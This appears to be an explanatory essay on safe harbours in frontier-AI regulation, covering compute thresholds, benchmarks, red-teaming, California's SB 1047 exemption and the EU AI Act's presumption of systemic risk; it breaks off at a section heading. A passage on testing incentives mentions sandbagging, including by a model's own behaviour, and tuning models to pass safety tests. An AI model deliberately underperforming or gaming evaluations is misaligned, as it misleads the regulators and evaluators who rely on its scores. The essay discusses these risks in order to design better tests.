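# Safe harbours and red-team protocols in AI regulation: what qualifies a developer for protection and how benchmark suites are kept credible

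## What a safe harbour is, and how a law decides which AI models it covers

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from a duty or from liability if the party meets conditions stated in advance. Tax, copyright and employment law contain many such rules. In recent years, legislators in the United States and Europe have written similar ones into laws and bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer that meets the conditions may be exempt from certain duties, or may have a stronger defence if a regulator or an injured person takes it to court. Whether a developer meets the conditions usually depends on the model's scores on standard sets of questions, the results of deliberate attempts to misuse it, or an outside body's judgement of both.

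*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) describes a safe harbour as a rule that particular facts comply with the law. The rule does not address other facts. Ordinary rules still apply to those, so falling outside the harbour is not in itself an offence. For example, more than a million American employers use E-Verify, a federal database, to check whether new employees may legally work (Texas Law, *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All*, 2025). An employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. An applicant whom the database misses because of a misspelt name can still prove the right to work with other documents.

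Searching for the term "safe harbour" is a poor way to find these rules. In *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, Davies (2026) searched the section titles of the US Code for "safe harbor" and found only a handful, compared with hundreds of uses in the annotations. Judges and officials mostly add the name later. The places to look in an AI bill are therefore the definitions, exceptions and enforcement clauses.

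Legislators like safe harbours because they put a precise rule inside a vague standard. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but leave everyone less sure of what they require. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as safety practice matures. Legislators who tie a safe harbour to a particular test are therefore assuming that the test is mature enough to rely on.

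### The four legal forms

An exemption prevents a duty from applying at all. A developer that concludes its model meets the conditions can release it without the safety plan or audit otherwise required. Unless the statute requires a filing, nobody has to check that conclusion before release. If a regulator later challenges it, American courts generally expect the developer to prove that it qualifies. Legislators who want proof earlier can require the developer to file a signed statement, with the test results, before release.

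A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that follows automatically in law from one fact unless the affected party overturns it with evidence. It can work against a developer, as when a model is presumed risky because it took a great deal of computation to train, or in the developer's favour, as when a developer is presumed compliant because it followed the approved standard. Drafters must choose how much evidence overturns the presumption, and they easily overlook this choice. Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* gives the US federal version, under which the party facing the presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whichever party already had it. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* gives a stronger version, which requires the party facing the presumption to prove that the presumed fact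 is more likely false than true.

Suppose a regulator presumes that a model is hazardous and the developer answers with a respectable set of test results. Under the federal rule, once a reasonable fact-finder could believe those results, the presumption drops out and the regulator must prove the hazard from the evidence alone. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble". Under the North Dakota rule, the developer must persuade the fact-finder that the model is not hazardous, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, which will be common because AI tests are so uncertain. The North Dakota commentary also warns that "conclusive" presumptions, which no evidence can overturn, are really rules of substantive law.

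An affirmative defence applies much later, usually after harm has occurred and someone has sued. FindLaw's legal dictionary defines it as a defence that does not deny the allegations but gives another reason why the defendant is not liable, which the defendant must prove. The claimant may therefore prove everything in the complaint and still lose. An AI developer may have to prove in 2029 what tests it ran in 2026 on a model it has since withdrawn, so the defence is of little use without the original records and a working copy of the model.

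Immunity can mean two different protections. Immunity from suit stops the case itself, and the defendant has to show only that it holds the protected status, not that it behaved lawfully. Immunity from liability is a defence on the merits, which the defendant may have to argue through a full trial. This distinction decided an appeal by Meta in August 2026. Facing thousands of lawsuits over allegedly addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, Meta invoked section 230, the US statute that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. It wanted an immediate appeal against rulings that let claims go forward. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that section 230 gives only a defence to liability and dismissed the appeal.

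Meta had relied on Section 230's words "no cause of action may be brought". The judges thought those words might overlap with the ban on liability beside them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) disagrees sharply, arguing that Congress added the phrase in 1996 to head off litigation. A drafter today can avoid this dispute with explicit wording like that of an antitrust statute the court cited, which grants "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". An AI bill that promises "immunity" without such wording may leave a developer paying for years of litigation before the protection helps.

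### Which models the law covers

These protections matter only to developers whose models the law covers. A duty to test for help with biological weapons would make no sense for a spam filter. Every frontier law therefore needs a threshold determination, the decision whether a model falls above or below the line at which the duties begin. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written just after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, explains that when the line is vague, some companies overcomply out of caution and others break the law by accident. It also surveys the possible measures for drawing the line, of which legislators have mostly used computation, money and capability.

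Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that went into making the model. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. The standard approximation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction afterwards costs about four operations more. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

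6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold common in American bills. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula is harder to apply to the many large models that send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, the active count gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations and the total count gives 9 × 10²⁵. The active count is the better estimate of the work done, but if a developer and a regulator used different counts, their results would differ by a factor of twenty and fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The formula also leaves out the computation used for later rounds of training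 and for generating artificial training data, so a statute has to specify whether those count.

The thresholds are set in total operations, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier laws and bills up to June 2026, mistakenly describes them as operations per second. It still gives a useful count from the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count relies on outside estimates and omits models that nobody has estimated, so the true numbers are probably higher.

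A law can set a financial threshold using the cost of training a model or the developer's income. CSIS reports that California and New York now combine a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which spares small firms and academic groups. However, a small company can still build a dangerous model. Adding a training-cost threshold to a computation threshold widens the law if exceeding either is enough, but narrows it if a model must exceed both, and narrows it further each year as computing gets cheaper.

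Legislators care about risk, and a model's capability is a closer proxy for risk than the amount of computation used to train it. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because each year developers get more capability from the same number of operations. American export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem. Officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operating speed, had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary machines caught up, and eventually found the measure itself obsolete. A capability threshold would not become outdated in this way. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, which makes the threshold awkward for rules about training, and a capability score is much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

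### What the tests consist of

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It lets people compare models, provided the models were not trained on the questions. Developers train on vast amounts of text from the internet, so a published question may well be in the training data, and a good score may then reflect memorised answers. Evaluators therefore use held-out sets, which are test items kept secret from developers so that they cannot train or tune their models on them.

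A benchmark tests every model with the same questions. A red team is a group of people, sometimes with automated tools, who try to make one model do harm and change their approach when an attempt fails. They might rephrase a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking parts or pose as a safety inspector. The results depend heavily on the team's skill and time, so a report that the red team found nothing means very little unless readers know who was on the team and how long they had.

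Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model completes a dangerous task on 2% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once will nearly always record a failure, while one who tries a hundred times will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the tester made too few attempts.

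### The two kinds of error

These tests check for a hazardous capability, an ability that would make a specified grave harm much easier to cause. They can mistakenly clear a hazardous model (a false negative) or lead to unnecessary duties for a harmless one (a false positive). Under a safe harbour, the authority agrees in advance to make no further inquiries once the conditions are met, accepting some false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

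In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten are hazardous, and the law exempts any model that scores below a cut-off on a test of dangerous abilities. A cut-off of 40 points exempts one hazardous model and leaves thirty harmless ones subject to the law. A cut-off of 60 exempts four hazardous models and leaves only five harmless ones subject to the law. The higher cut-off therefore exempts twenty-five more harmless models but also three more hazardous ones, so it is better only if exempting a hazardous model does less than about eight times as much harm as regulating a harmless one.

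Suppose each hazardous model that the law misses adds a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, the usual threshold for a catastrophe in American bills. The expected cost is $10 million per model, so the stricter cut-off is better unless the duties cost each developer of a harmless model more than about $1.2 million. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a legislator who picks a cut-off is guessing at them. Only a more accurate test would both miss fewer hazardous models and burden fewer developers of harmless ones.

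The arithmetic also assumes that the law will not change the scores, but experience with other safe harbours suggests it will. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special-education pupils made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to Texas Law. Districts reduced the share to avoid the flag, although no rule required them to.

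AI developers will have the same incentive, but whether they want a high or low score depends on what they claim. A developer that seeks an exemption because its model is weak benefits from a low capability score. It can get one by testing half-heartedly or by sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below true ability. A model's own behaviour can also produce a low score. A developer that admits its model is powerful and relies on its safeguards benefits from a high safety score, which it can get by tuning the model to refuse the specific requests on the test. "Safe harbour" can also mean a company's promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts for testing its model in good faith. That promise protects researchers rather than developers, and a law can offer either protection without the other.

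The same behaviour can support both a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous and a claim that its safeguards are strong. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores low on a test of biological knowledge and high on a test of safe conduct, but it still has the knowledge, which anyone who gets past the refusals can use. Evaluators therefore need to know which claim the developer is making before they can choose a fair test. They should test a claim of weakness by removing the refusals and helping the model perform as well as it can. If the developer claims strong safeguards, they should leave the refusals in place and attack them as hard as a determined misuser would.

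## Exempting a model that is weaker than one known to be safe: California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down and write a safety plan before training began. Until June of that year, the bill also exempted a developer from most of these duties if it showed that its model was too weak to help cause a catastrophe. The easiest way to show this was to point to a stronger model that already counted as safe. Lawmakers deleted the exemption three months before the governor vetoed the bill, so no developer ever claimed it. Its clauses are still useful because they are detailed enough to show when exempting models by comparison works and when it fails.

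The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version of the bill, describes a "positive safety determination" that every developer of a covered model had to consider before training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, made this optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption".

### Which models needed an exemption

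The April bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance, as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This second criterion allowed for improvements in training methods.

The words "in 2024" tied the standard to one year's methods, so developers would need less computation each year to reach it, and the law would cover more models over time. Without the date, the standard would have risen as frontier models improved. A stray "in 2024" also remained elsewhere in the March definition, and the Senate Judiciary Committee notes that Wiener agreed to delete it.

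Nobody could check a model against this standard in the spring of 2024, because no known model had used that much computation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June, puts the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a borderline model would have had to guess how a hypothetical model would score on benchmarks that the bill did not name.

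A covered model could lack hazardous capabilities, which the bill defined as abilities to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. These harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen data) to bring it out.

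To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and possible later changes to the model.

### Claiming the exemption before training

A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected its model to score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and to have no greater general capability. A reference model is one already accepted as safe enough. Under SB 1047, it could be a model the bill did not cover that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model that already held the exemption. The EU also lets developers compare a model with a reference model, but as evidence against a presumption of risk.

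Using another exempt model as the reference made good economic sense because the expensive testing would happen only once, at the frontier. Suppose one company trains the most powerful model so far, tests it at length and claims the exemption. A rival planning a weaker model can rely on that testing and claim its own exemption before training starts, and it only has to show that its model will be weaker.

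Comparing a new model with a non-covered one would have been useful much less often. A non-covered model had used less than 10²⁶ operations and fell short of the 2024 performance standard. A new model that scored lower would also fall short, so the bill could cover it only if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Few companies would use that much compute on a general-purpose model that does worse than smaller ones. They might do so for a specialised model, such as one trained on genetic sequences, which doesn't need to answer questions about history or law. That model could help someone design a pathogen even if it failed every general benchmark.

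The comparison used the benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, which measured general performance and did not test biological, chemical or cyberattack skills. The developer also had to follow official guidance and industry best practice, which might have called for more. The option of comparing a model with a non-covered one therefore suited the models that general benchmarks reveal least about.

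The developer also had to make the comparison before the model existed. Developers routinely train small versions of a model and extrapolate from them, which predicts average performance better than particular abilities. A long list of benchmarks makes the forecast harder, since even a weaker model may beat the reference model on one of them by luck. A company that hoped to beat the best exempt model on even one benchmark could not honestly use this route.

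### Testing after training

A developer that could not make the forecast could still train its model. It first had to take the ordinary precautions, including security against well-resourced attackers, a way to shut the model down and a written safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model under that protocol. If the results ruled out a hazardous capability, it could claim the exemption from then on.

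The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would count as passing. Because the developer wrote these down before training, it could not quietly switch to an easier test after seeing the scores. It could amend the protocol but had to send the new version within ten business days to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created.

The developer also had to explain how its testing accounted for fine-tuning by outside experts who were trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities. This is a fairly strong elicitation requirement, because a company's own staff may have little desire to find such abilities. The testing also had to allow for later modifications, which the bill defined broadly enough to include further training, new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards, so a developer could not present a model's refusals as a lack of ability.

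There were good reasons for this requirement. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a rougher calculation about GPT-4. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, the model was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI claimed that fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples began to change its models' behaviour. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training. Changing a model's behaviour is much easier than giving it a new ability, but testing the model only as shipped would miss both kinds of change.

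The April bill did not limit how much later modification the developer had to consider. With enough extra training, any model can become a different and much stronger one, so a strict reading would have made the exemption impossible to qualify for. The bill also did not specify the size of the safety margin. The developer had to explain how its procedure included one, but either 1% or 50% would have fitted the wording.

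April's amendments required the procedure to also address the risk that someone could use the model to modify models or build new ones in ways that created hazardous capabilities. A model with little knowledge of pathogens that is very good at training other models could fail for this reason.

Finally, the protocol had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. An outsider could then check the written method, but replicating the tests would also require access to the model, which these clauses did not provide. The developer had to file its methods and results with the Division within 30 days after release. No official had to approve them, so a model could have been in public use for a month before the state saw the evidence that it was harmless.

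The exemption was "limited" because an exempt developer kept a few duties. For example, the developer had to report some safety incidents within 72 hours, including unsafe behaviour by a model acting on its own.

### What happened if the developer was wrong

Developers would have judged their own models under this scheme, and some would have done so poorly. To address outright lies, the bill required a developer to certify the basis of its claim to the Division under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly certified invented scores would have committed a crime.

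An honest mistake in a developer's pre-training forecast did not count as a violation of the bill if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had the ordinary precautions in place. It makes sense to count the 30 days from the end of training, because no one can compare the forecast with the model before then. However, a developer that discovered an honest mistake on day 40 could not use the clause, so it would have had a reason not to report it when the state most needed to know. Counting from discovery would remove that incentive, although the state might then struggle to prove when the developer found out. A drafter could combine the two by requiring a full test soon after training and a report soon after any later discovery.

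Stopping the model would also do little good if the developer had already published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because other people could keep running their copies. The good-faith clause covered only the determination made before training, so a developer that tested its finished model and drew the wrong conclusion had to show that its conclusion was reasonable.

Under the bill, a developer lost the exemption if its determination turned out to be inaccurate because it had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its testing. A weakness was reasonably foreseeable if someone on a short list had already identified it by the time the developer released the model. The list included any other developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Division, and any independent standards or testing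 body that NIST or the Division had cited.

Suppose a developer lets its model try each dangerous task once, sees no success and claims the exemption. The model later completes one of them after many attempts. The developer loses its protection if NIST had already warned that a single attempt misses rare successes, but has a good argument for keeping it if nobody on the list had noticed the problem.

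This is a better rule than asking a judge, years later, whether the testing was "adequate", because it gives the judge something to look up and the standard rises as people discover new flaws. But the list had two problems. A rival's discovery counted even if the rival had never published it, so a developer could lose its protection by overlooking something it had no way to know. The bill would have set up confidential meetings for developers to share safety practices, but nothing guaranteed that the discovery would come up there. And a well-known academic paper on the same flaw did not count unless its authors belonged to a body that NIST or the Division had cited. A public register of known test weaknesses, open to submissions from anyone, would have solved both problems.

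The April bill was also unclear about whether a developer kept its exemption when a weakness came to light after release. The developer might have kept it because nobody had identified the weakness in time, or lost it because it could no longer "reasonably exclude" the danger. An expiry date would have settled the matter by making the developer test again with newer methods.

A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption had to fulfil all the duties it had skipped. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

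### Why a weaker model can still be dangerous

One strength of exemption by comparison is that a chain of exemptions cannot raise the measured scores. If model B scores below model A on every benchmark, and model C scores below model B on every benchmark, then C also scores below A. If each new model had only to be "about as strong" as the last, a developer could raise the scores in small steps.

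The benchmarks need to measure the abilities that make a model dangerous, but those in SB 1047 measured general performance. The invented scores below are for three models, each exempt by comparison with the one before. A model is hazardous if it scores 50 or more on the virology test, which is not one of the relevant benchmarks.

| Model | General knowledge | Coding | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
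| A, tested and exempt | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| B, compared with A | 78 | 68 | 40 |
| C, compared with B | 75 | 65 | 60 |

Model C is hazardous even though it passes the only two comparisons anyone makes. The second condition, that the new model have no greater general capability than the reference, might exclude it from the exemption. But the bill did not define general capability, and a developer that used the same benchmarks to judge it would learn nothing new.

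The abilities of general-purpose models tend to rise and fall together, so a model that is worse at everything on the list will usually be worse at virology too. This assumption is weakest when developers train on unusual data, as they do for specialised scientific models. A legislator could keep the comparison and guard against this by also requiring a test for each listed hazard at every link in the chain. This would take the follower more work than a paper comparison, but much less than a full investigation.

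A chain of exemptions also concentrates errors. If twenty developers claim exemptions by comparison with a model whose tests were wrong, all twenty exemptions depend on the same mistake. Twenty separate tests would also produce some errors, but probably not all at once. The bill did not specify what would happen to the later exemptions if the first became invalid, and their developers might reasonably argue that they had relied on it in good faith. A workable version would need a record of which exemptions depend on which, and a fixed period for the affected developers to test their own models.

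### How the wording changed

The 5 June amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". This made the exemption easier to claim, or at least made it clearer that the exemption did not require proof.

The amendments also removed the benchmark criterion, which would have covered more models over time, from the definition of a covered model. A model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the threshold would rise every year as computing got cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations already cost about $70 million. At that price,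 $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and if the price halves it buys 2.9 × 10²⁶, so the new definition would cover fewer models over time.

They also broke the exemption, apparently by accident. A developer still had to show lower scores on all benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, but that definition no longer mentioned any benchmarks. A developer could have argued that no benchmarks were relevant, so it met the condition automatically. The Division was due to issue guidance on the relevant benchmarks by July 2026, which might have fixed this. A statute that relies on a test should name the test, or the body that chooses it, in the same clause.

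Another June change affected what counted as hazardous. The April bill compared a world with the new model to a world with no covered models, while the June text compared it to a world that already had the exempt ones. thezvi welcomed this because a developer would no longer be responsible for help that people could already get from a harmless model. But the baseline could now move. A developer that used the testing route could claim an exemption for a model stronger than any before it, and that model would then become part of the baseline for the next. A series of models could each add a little help with a dangerous task, none of it "significant" on its own, until the last was far more dangerous than anyone would have exempted at the start. Fixing the baseline at a stated date would prevent this.

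### Why an Assembly committee removed the exemption

After the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. One of its two reasons was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not know whether its model qualified without training it, and could not train it until it knew.

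That objection misdescribes the bill. Developers could take the precautions, train the model without an exemption and test it afterwards. The committee's markup of the bill shows the clause that allowed this, struck out. The complaint about forecasts is fair, but it applies only to exemptions claimed before training. The committee could have deleted that option and kept the exemption based on testing.

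The committee's other reason, which applied to both, was that the whole bill rested on the idea that models above a certain amount of computation are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its answer was to let the Division adjust the computation thresholds from 2027. This would correct false positives for a whole class of models at once, rather than one model at a time as the exemption had. Raising a threshold saves the regulator from examining hundreds of claims, but it also exempts any unusually dangerous model below the new threshold.

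Some of the bill's supporters thought that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety. The developer of a plainly weak covered model would now have to write a protocol, assess the model, certify compliance every year and, from 2028, pay for an outside audit. With the exemption, it might have needed to file only one certificate. Just before the removal, thezvi had argued that the exemption handled false positives very well, since a developer whose model was weaker than ones known to be harmless only had to point that out.

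This argument holds for every model that was in fact harmless, but it overlooks those that developers would have wrongly exempted. Compulsory assessment and audit would have been a real gain for those models. Nobody knows how many there would have been, but several would probably have been specialised models, because the pre-training comparison used general benchmarks. Assessment and audit would probably have cost little compared with the $100 million of computing power that a model needed before the bill covered it, and the committee described the requirements as "not onerous". The case for keeping an exemption was therefore strongest for models that had passed real tests after training. The committee offered little argument against exempting those models beyond its view that all large models are risky.

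When the committee removed the exemption, it also closed a loophole that could have made the exemption unnecessary. The bill had placed few duties on "derivative" models, which it defined to include unmodified copies. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was free of most requirements.

### Perjury and vagueness

Critics argued that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for an honest mistake. Brookings reports that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to prison simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Under Californian law, however, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model's performance are not perjury, and that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. Some critics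 still feared that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. The legislature replaced it with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government, which Brookings thought might make little practical difference. A drafter can reduce the worry further by having the developer certify facts, such as which tests it ran and what they showed, and state its forecast separately as an opinion.

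The complaint of vagueness was better founded. Researchers at Caltech called it virtually impossible to guarantee that no use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Brookings answers that the bill by then required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly disclaimed certainty. That is a good reply about the standard of proof, although the April wording had been closer to what the critics feared. But a developer reading the exemption would still have had to decide what "manifestly" harmless meant, how close was "close" to a hazardous capability, and how to measure general capability, and careful lawyers could have disagreed on all three.

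### The final bill and the veto

The legislature's last amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a much older standard from negligence law. Brookings judged that the new standard gave developers more legal certainty but was probably less rigorous. The final bill kept the written protocol and required annual outside audits. At Anthropic's request, it also allowed the attorney general to sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent, and not for careless practices beforehand.

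Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Wiener called the decision a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom proposed a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, to devise new rules.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The exemption might have met part of this objection by releasing large models that had proved harmless, but the Assembly had removed it in June. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. An exemption cannot fix that, because it only removes models from a law's reach.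 To cover dangerous small models, California would have needed a threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train.

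## Rebutting a presumption of risk: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases its strictest rules for general-purpose models on what a model can do, and uses training computation only as a first indication. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it is among the most capable and so presents "systemic risk". The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) can try to show otherwise. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

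### Which models the presumption covers

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it decides, using criteria in an annex, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

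The presumption of risk applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. They exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather. SB 1047's general benchmarks would have been a poor measure of a very large model trained only on genetic sequences. Under the EU rules, such a model would probably not count as general-purpose, so its provider would have no presumption to rebut.

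The guidelines also specify much of what counts as training computation. A provider must include the operations it used to generate private training data, even data it discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, all 100 count. It can leave out testing, red-teaming, failed experiments, and the training of any "parent" model that the new model learned to imitate (a technique called distillation). The distillation exclusion could keep a small but capable model under the threshold, because the computation behind much of its ability does not count.

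The provider's estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider that carefully estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold without knowing it. This is possible for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, so a cautious provider in that range would measure more precisely or notify the Commission anyway.

### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will. Because companies reserve computing power long before they use it, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main training run, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring the computation it uses for the rest of the model's life, since later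 training also counts.

The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method behind it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider.

### Arguing against the classification

A provider must submit its arguments with the notification, so it may have to make them before the model exists. SB 1047's pre-training comparison created the same problem, and the Commission also solves it by accepting forecasts. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, either achieved or predicted, and the provider might extrapolate the predictions from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture and size, how the provider selected the training data, and which tools the model will use.

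A provider's most promising argument is that its model will not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risk in the legal sense, however harmful it may be in other ways. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations starts from a better position than one that used 9 × 10²⁵.

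The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. A new model that only equals the best of 2025 may therefore have a good case for rebutting the presumption in 2027, although it could help someone build a weapon just as much as the 2025 models could. SB 1047's April text avoided this problem by tying its standard to 2024.

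A provider could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the model still poses the underlying risks and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens and monitors its users for misuse can cite both measures as part of its work to reduce risk, but they do not exempt it from that work. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model that would present no systemic risk without its safeguards, and it is hard to think of one.

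Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a less clear case. It can reduce a model's ability to help with an attack, not just make it refuse more often, and the guidelines list data selection among the relevant information. But the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, lists such filtering as a safety mitigation. A provider that relies on filtering would do better to test the model and show that it lacks the ability than to describe the filter.

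### How much discretion the Commission keeps

Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments and treats a successful rebuttal as exceptional. The guidelines add that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that does not appear in Article 52. If the provider cannot demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risk, the rebuttal fails. This is closer to North Dakota's rule on presumptions than to the US federal rule, because respectable test results are not enough and uncertainty counts against the provider. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose rebuttal is rejected could argue there that "manifestly" sets the standard too high.

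The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary, and notes that it can be difficult to show that abilities will not emerge in a model. The Commission decides which models are the most advanced, which benchmarks matter and how large a gap is enough. Its Joint Research Centre has proposed ways of scoring models for this purpose, but Article 51 still names no benchmark, so a provider cannot know in advance what score it would need.

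Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. The Commission must give reasons for its decision either way. But Article 52 sets no deadline, and the provider has all the duties until it learns that its arguments have been accepted. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a developer could have claimed the exemption without any official's approval. The European procedure makes an unjustified claim much less dangerous, but a provider with a justified claim gains little from it if the decision takes a year.

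After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the information the provider supplied turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the annex criteria.

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated under the annex criteria can ask for reassessment. It must wait at least six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model falls under the rules because of the presumption. That model may stop being among the most advanced within a year or two, yet its provider has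 no stated procedure for having it removed. A legislator who adopts a moving standard should let both kinds of provider apply again.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

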